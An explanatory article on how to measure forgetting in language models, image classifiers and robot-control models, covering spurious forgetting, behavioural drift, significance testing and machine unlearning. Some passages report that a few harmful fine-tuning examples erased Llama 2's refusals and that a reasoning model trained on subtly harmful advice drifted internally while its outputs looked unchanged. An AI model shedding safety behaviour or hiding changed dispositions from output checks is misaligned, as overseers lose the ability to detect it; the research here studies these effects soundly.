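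*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* uses invented biographies, which allow a stricter test. After a model had learned to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, it was trained on 20,000 new ones. Its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps and had risen to about 20% by the end.

The researchers then took copies of the checkpoints, fine-tuned each for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was still 96% for the checkpoint from the end of the stage. This fine-tuning included none of the tested facts, and knowing one invented person's birthday doesn't help in guessing another's, so the model must have kept the facts. An answer had to be entirely correct to count toward the 96%, but only its first token had to be correct to count toward the 10% and 20%. The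 gap between output and stored knowledge was therefore at least as large as these figures suggest.

This is the strongest evidence that a model's output accuracy can collapse while its knowledge stays almost intact. However, the setting was small and artificial. The later stage also used a learning rate 200 times lower than pre-training, although the study reports the same effect with other learning rates.

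Its safety experiment is less convincing. Llama 2 refused 100% of harmful requests at first, none after training on ten examples, and about 99% after further training on ten refusals. The study treats this as recovery of the original safety training, but ten refusals might be enough to teach any capable model to refuse. Ruling this out would require using the same ten refusals to train a model that had never had safety training.

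A model can even recover some of its recall of old facts without being trained on them again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented facts, A and B, and then on new facts whose answers overlapped only with B's. Recall of A collapsed early in the new stage, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. Since the model was not trained on A again, it must still have stored the facts that it recalled after the collapse.

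Palit and colleagues explain this with a small memory model in which each fact links a key (its subject) to a value (its answer). The keys have a common component of strength α. Learning a new fact therefore also changes the internal state of every old one. When the new answers all lie in one part of the vocabulary, the errors on the new facts push in the same direction, and the state h of every old fact moves approximately according to

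dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their own states. The old states keep their positions relative to one another, but the common shift favours the new answers, so the model stops producing A's.

A normalisation layer, which rescales every state to the same length, later reverses the shift. A larger shift takes up more of that fixed length and leaves less for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, and further training shrinks it. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting decline.

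The team confirmed the main step in a transformer, where subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse. In a pre-trained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts. But when the new answers overlapped with those of both A and B, recall of both sets declined slowly and steadily and did not recover. The same kind of training can therefore hide knowledge or gradually erase it, depending on the new data.

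A single mid-stage test could fall at the bottom of such a collapse, so it helps to test several checkpoints. If accuracy on a control task falls, the experimenter can repeat the test with worked examples or a different wording. If the old answers return, the model still had the knowledge. If they don't, that doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because another prompt might have worked.

### Refusals, languages and other behaviour

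Question-and-answer tests miss changes that users would notice, such as shorter answers or more refusals. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, count any systematic change that harms a model's abilities, behaviour or reliability as forgetting. They divide what they measure into three groups:

- CAN covers what the model can do with an ideal prompt, including knowledge, reasoning, and robustness to rewording, new subjects and other languages.
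- WILL covers what it does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes and how long its answers are.
- HOW covers how reliably it carries out instructions, such as keeping to a format, using software tools and remembering commitments over a conversation.

The suite adapts 28 existing benchmarks and calculates 52 measures, 14 of which use another language model to judge the answers. Thede and colleagues compared ten judge models and found that the measured changes differed by only about one percentage point between them.

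They tested seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, before and after training on legal or medical material. The training used either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers while a penalty limits how far it moves from the original model.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss forgetting. After the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its score rose by 0.4% on a harder version of MMLU and by 0.7% on an instruction-following test, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 40 points counts as −20%. The next table gives some average changes after supervised fine-tuning on legal data.

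| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma, mostly because of mathematics and code. Llama's multilingual score fell by up to 29.4%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

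DPO caused much less change. To check that this was not an effect of the data, the team trained with both methods on the same amount and mix of data, at the same learning rate. The average loss was 12.7% with supervised fine-tuning and less than 3% with DPO. DPO could also reverse some earlier damage. When it followed supervised fine-tuning, Llama's loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%. But DPO also caused some losses, including a 7.1% decline in Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests.

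Some of these changes may not be forgetting. Someone who trains a model on short legal answers may want short answers. Gemma's tendency to attempt incomplete tasks fell by 54.9%, but declining a task that lacks necessary information can be the right response. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs whose value depends on the application. It is therefore best to treat the measures of behaviour as a list of changes to inspect, and not to add them to the losses in knowledge.

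Relative changes can also mislead when a model starts near chance. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 30% to 27%, the relative loss is 10%, but the model has lost three of its five percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Equal scores, unequal retention

Two models with the same score at the end of one training stage can differ in how well they keep the new ability during the next. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on general web text, then on text about music, then on text about chemistry. In some runs they mixed part of the music text into the web text. They continued the music stage until the model stopped improving.

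The amount of music text in the first stage made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music at the end of the second stage, the music stage. After the chemistry stage, however, the models trained on more music text in the first stage predicted music better. A control test given only after the music stage would have shown almost no difference between the models.

Because the models with early exposure had also seen more music text overall, Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model saw each music text exactly once, in either the first or the second stage. Moving more of the music text to the first stage made the models worse at music before the chemistry stage but better after it. One further stage of training can therefore reverse the models' ranking.

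Most of the experiments used models with 135 million parameters. Early exposure usually helped models with one billion parameters too, but it made no noticeable difference to this kind of retention in one set of runs, where the second stage taught the model to follow instructions.

The team looked for the same pattern in OLMo 2, a released model with seven billion parameters. They trained its instruction-following version on chemistry and measured forgetting on each of 50,000 examples from its instruction training. Forgetting was about a quarter as large for examples the base model had predicted well as for unfamiliar ones, even when the instruction-trained model had predicted both equally well before the chemistry training. The team could not control OLMo 2's pre-training data, so this result is only a correlation, but it agrees with the controlled experiments.

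A developer who expects others to fine-tune a model should therefore train a copy further as a trial, then repeat the control tests on it. One trial can't cover everything users might do, but it can reveal differences that would otherwise appear only after release.

### Loss on held-out text

Feng and colleagues measured forgetting with loss instead of accuracy. Perplexity, a closely related measure, is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

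If the original training data is available, loss on a held-out part of it measures forgetting directly. Loss needs no prompt, answer format or correction for guessing. It is also more sensitive than accuracy, which can stay the same while the probability of the right answer falls from 90% to 60%. Feng and colleagues chose loss because their models were so small that accuracy would have been noisy and close to chance. They also cite earlier work in which models with the same pre-training loss performed equally well on other tasks.

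In *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) question whether perplexity is a good measure of forgetting and propose measures of how well a model remembers entities, such as particular people and places.

Averaging the loss over all tokens can hide forgetting. Suppose one token in a hundred is a name or date that the model used to predict with a probability of 50%. If that probability falls to 0.5%, the model has effectively forgotten these facts, but the average loss rises by only 0.046. A change of style that lowers the probability of every token by a relative 4.5% raises the average loss by the same amount and may do no harm.

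Evidence that loss predicts performance doesn't settle this either if it comes from comparing models that have only been pre-trained, because later stages can change a model's style.

One remedy is to calculate the loss for each question on the answer tokens only. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the loss would cover only the tokens of "Canberra". This combines the sensitivity of loss with the detail of counting flips, and it works even when the model would have wrapped its answer in code. The result still depends on the prompt. A model may give "Canberra" a low probability only because it now tends to begin its answers with "The answer is".

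## How can the measures be combined, and how large must a drop be to count?

A drop in a score is evidence of forgetting only if it is larger than the differences that arise by chance from the choice of test questions, the randomness of training and the order of the stages. Once researchers have measured these differences, they can combine output accuracy, probes, fine-tuning and CKA to narrow down what a model has lost.

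### Sampling error

If a model answers a share p of n test questions correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is roughly how far a score on one random set of questions tends to be from the score on all possible questions of the same kind. RoBERTa scored about 93% when classifying the emotions in tweets, and the test set has 2,000 tweets, according to dair-ai's *Dataset Card for "emotion"*. The standard error of that score is therefore 0.57 points.

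If two scores come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is √(0.57² + 0.57²), or 0.81 points. A difference conventionally counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, so the threshold here is about 1.6 points. RoBERTa's half-point fall over the five physics stages amounts to only ten tweets, and noise could easily account for it.

Both checkpoints answered the same questions, however, so a paired test is more sensitive. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such tests for any two models that share a test set. Suppose 60 tweets went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right. (These counts are invented, since Cossu and colleagues report only averages.) If each flip was equally likely to go either way, the test statistic is

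z = (60 − 50) / √(60 + 50) = 0.95

This is well below the usual threshold of 1.96. With 12 losses and 2 gains, the net loss would still be ten tweets, but z would be 2.7. The same half-point drop can therefore be noise or a clear result, so experimenters should save every answer and not just the average. The test shows only whether losses outnumber gains, so estimating how many answers the model forgot requires the chance-adjusted count of flips described earlier.

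A drop that isn't significant doesn't prove that nothing was lost. With 60 losses and 50 gains, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 1.5. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that anyone who reports no change should also report how large a change the test could have missed.

Language models add more noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers to each question helps. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference, 8 for a paired test, and 2 to 4 for a paired test on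 averaged answers.

### Thousands of frames from 150 clips

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent, which isn't true of the video frames in CORe50. Its test set has 150 clips, one for each of 50 objects in each of three settings, and each clip has about 300 frames, for roughly 45,000 frames in all. If the frames were independent, ResNet101's final score of 74.35% would have a standard error of only 0.2 points. But a network that mistakes a cup for a can in one frame will probably do the same in the next frame of the clip.

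Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on frame i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different frames from the same clip. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

The correction requires the result for each frame, but we can make a cautious estimate without it by counting each clip as a single observation. The standard error of ResNet's loss is then 4.0 points. The loss was 20.4 points, about five times the standard error, so sampling error can't explain it.

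On the same count, the 12-layer BEiT's loss of 3.7 points is only about one standard error. The true standard error is probably smaller, because frames from one clip aren't identical and a paired test would reduce it. But the averages alone aren't enough to show that BEiT forgot anything. Cossu and colleagues also report each model's best accuracy on the test set, which introduces the same kind of bias as measuring forgetting from a peak.

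### Seeds, heads and the order of stages

Repeating the training can change a score more than changing the questions would. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times to reason in Greek. They changed only the random seed, which determined the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

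With 1,000 test questions, the sampling error is ±3.4 points, less than half the gap between the best and worst runs. The worst run's low score partly reflects formatting, because the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs.

The standard deviation across the three runs, σ, was 4.4 points. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points between two training methods, a study needs about

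2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs of each method. That is 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2. Even these numbers are uncertain, because three runs are too few to estimate σ well. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

More runs reduce random error but not a consistent bias. All 12 fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared seemed to have lost about three points on commonsense questions. When they asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

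RoBERTa's probe scores on the tweets show how much can depend on the choice of checkpoint.

| | Original | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 60.05 | 59.15 | 59.85 | 57.00 | 54.10 | 58.05 |
| Points lost | – | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.05 | 5.95 | 2.00 |

A study that stopped after stage 2 would have reported almost no forgetting, and one that stopped after stage 4 would have reported a loss of six points. The standard error of each loss is about 1.6 points, so the choice of tweets doesn't explain the low score at stage 4. The network may have lost something and relearned it, or that particular head may have trained badly. Training several heads on each checkpoint's stored features would help separate these explanations, and it takes very little compute.

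Repeating only the last part of an experiment leaves out the variation from earlier parts. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, studied methods that make a trained network forget chosen data on purpose. If a researcher trains I original networks and runs the later stage J times on each, the variance of the average result is

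(σ₁² + σ₂² / J) / I

Here σ₁² is the variance between original networks and σ₂² is the variance between later runs on the same network. Increasing J reduces only the second term. If both variances are 4, ten later runs on one original network give a standard error of 2.1 points, while two later runs on each of five original networks give 1.1. The team trained 75 original image networks for each dataset and ran each method ten times on every network. When the methods removed a whole class, results usually varied more between original networks than between later runs on the same network.

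Few researchers can repeat the pre-training of a large language model, and a developer who wants to know what one model has forgotten doesn't need to. But a general claim, such as that self-supervised training prevents forgetting, needs evidence from several pre-trained models.

The order of the stages matters too. The CORe50 project page reports ten runs of a small network that learned the 50 objects from eight batches of video, with the batches in a different order each time. Final accuracy ranged from 44% to 62%, even though every run used the same data. Other random choices may explain some of that spread.

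### A full study, step by step

The procedure below extends the one that Cossu and colleagues used for control tasks.

1. Choose the control tasks, scoring rules and training settings before seeing any results, and decide how small a loss would matter. If 5.5% of the answers flip, as in the example with 60 losses and 50 gains, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss requires about 4,300 questions. A half-point loss requires about 17,000.
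2. Prepare the baselines. A network without pre-training shows the headroom, and an exclusion baseline, if affordable, shows what the other stages teach. Test the original checkpoint twice with different seeds as well. Kaplan calls this a null test, and the difference should be close to zero.
3. Run the stages, save a checkpoint after each one, and confirm that the model learned the new material.
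4. Score every checkpoint on the control tasks without retraining it, and save each answer. If the model has no head for a task, train one on the original checkpoint's features and use it unchanged throughout.
5. Freeze each backbone and train several new linear heads on its features, with the same settings at every checkpoint.
6. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on a small part of the control training data, then fine-tune new copies on all of it.
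7. Compute the corrected version of CKA between each checkpoint and the original, on the control inputs and on inputs from the new stages. Compare the original with an untrained network too, as a baseline.
8. Repeat the whole sequence with new seeds and in different orders.
9. Compare the checkpoints with paired tests, group related questions, and report confidence intervals.

The last step also needs a correction for the number of comparisons. Five checkpoints and four control tasks make 20 comparisons. If these are independent and the model has forgotten nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 20. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that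 rankings need both paired tests and a correction of this kind.

### Reading the results together

In the table below, "steady" means any change is smaller than the limit chosen in the first step. Each pattern has at least one alternative explanation, which usually takes another test to rule out.

| Result | What it supports | Rival explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output accuracy down, probe steady | The old head no longer matches the features | The network lost its old features and learned equally useful ones later | Compare with an exclusion baseline |
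| Probe down, fine-tuning steady | The features are less useful to a linear classifier, but the control data can repair them | Fine-tuning taught the task from scratch | Measure the headroom and fine-tune on fewer examples |
| Output, probe and fine-tuning all down | The model lost something that the control data can't replace | The later checkpoint needs different training settings | Try the same wide range of settings at both checkpoints |
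| CKA down, probe and fine-tuning steady | The features changed in a way that doesn't affect the task | The model lost something that the control doesn't test | Add other tasks and altered inputs |
| CKA steady, probe down | The model lost features with little variance, which CKA barely registers | The head trained badly at one checkpoint | Train more heads |
| Everything steady | Any loss on this task is below the chosen limit | The stage taught the model very little | Test the new material |

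In Kaplan's experiments, steady outputs hid a real change, though in behaviour rather than ability. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. As the share increased, the model's activations moved steadily along directions associated with undesirable traits. But with reasoning on, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, its answers to the test questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the answers also changed steadily as the share increased. A control task for a reasoning model should therefore be run both with and without reasoning.

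### Image classifiers that forget on purpose

Lanyon and colleagues studied machine unlearning, which is deliberate forgetting. The best comparison for an unlearned network is one that never trained on the unwanted data. *Erased, but Not Gone* makes this comparison with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, between trained networks from which unlearning methods removed the aeroplane class and reference networks trained without it. The probes were new linear heads trained on all ten classes.

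| Network | Output accuracy, aeroplanes | Probe accuracy, aeroplanes | Probe accuracy, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.20 | 98.11 |
| Trained without aeroplanes | 0.00 | 45.14 | 98.26 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 46.02 | 98.08 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 70.24 | 97.37 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 74.68 | 97.45 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 83.38 | 98.10 |

The four unlearning methods look equally successful by output accuracy, but their probe scores differ. The reference network scored 45.14% on the probe without training on any aeroplanes, using features learned from the other nine classes and from earlier training on CIFAR-100. A score of 45% is therefore not a sign that a network remembers aeroplanes. The relevant measure is the excess over the reference score, which is 38 points for POUR-P and less than one point for SCRUB.

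CKA gives a different result for SCRUB. To estimate the expected similarity, the team trained ten reference networks with different seeds, none of which saw aeroplanes, and compared them with one another on the aeroplane images. The interval for those scores ran from 0.78 to 0.84, while SCRUB's average similarity to the reference networks was 0.52. SCRUB's features therefore differ from the reference networks' features by more than the choice of seed explains. Because CKA can mislead, this doesn't show that SCRUB's network still contains information about aeroplanes.

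The team then fine-tuned the networks on five aeroplane images and counted the epochs until accuracy on new aeroplanes reached 90%.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without aeroplanes | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SCRUB's fast recovery is misleading, because a network that gets every other class wrong may just be answering "aeroplane" to everything. Amnesiac never recovered despite its high probe score, so a linearly readable class isn't always quick to relearn. SSD's probe score was 25 points above the reference, and it relearned the class sooner with less damage to the others. This is stronger evidence of leftover knowledge, although three runs is a small sample.

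### Robots in altered surroundings

A control task can also miss forgetting when its test conditions are too close to the training conditions. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied Pi0, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They used four suites of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and trained the model on the tasks in each suite one after another. Half of every training batch came from stored examples of earlier tasks.

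After the model learned each task, the team tested it on every task it had learned so far. One set of tests used the standard scenes, and another changed one of seven things, including the lighting, the camera position, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. They measured forgetting as the average drop in success rate from just after the model learned a task to each later checkpoint.

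| Suite | Success after learning, standard scenes | Success after learning, altered scenes | Points forgotten, standard scenes | Points forgotten, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79 | 52 | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | 91 | 64 | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | 72 | 47 | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 56 | 18 | −3.6 | 16 |

The model forgot almost nothing on the standard scenes and improved slightly in three suites, but it lost most of its initial success on the altered scenes. The loss in points was smallest on LIBERO-10 only because the model started with just 18 points there. The stored examples came only from standard scenes, which may have narrowed what the model could handle.

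To look for the change inside the model, the team used CKA to compare each task's features just after learning with those at the end of training. Drift on the altered scenes was about the same as on the standard ones in the part that processes images, slightly greater where the model combines images with language, and greatest in the part that generates movements. The team interprets the size of these differences cautiously because the recordings for the two kinds of scene came from different checkpoints.

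They also trained linear probes to predict the position of the object the robot was handling. Probes trained on standard scenes did very badly on altered ones, often worse than always guessing the average position. New probes trained on altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy, so the features still contained useful information in a different arrangement. But this pattern held at nearly every checkpoint, apparently including those from just after the model learned a task, when it still succeeded on many altered scenes. The different arrangement alone therefore doesn't explain why performance later collapsed.

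The study used one model and one seed, and a few combinations of task and alteration had only four test scenes. At a 50% success rate, four scenes give a standard error of 25 percentage points, so results for individual combinations can be very unreliable. The main finding is more reliable because average losses on the altered scenes were large in all four suites, each a separate training sequence, but it may not hold for other robot models or other ways of reusing old examples.
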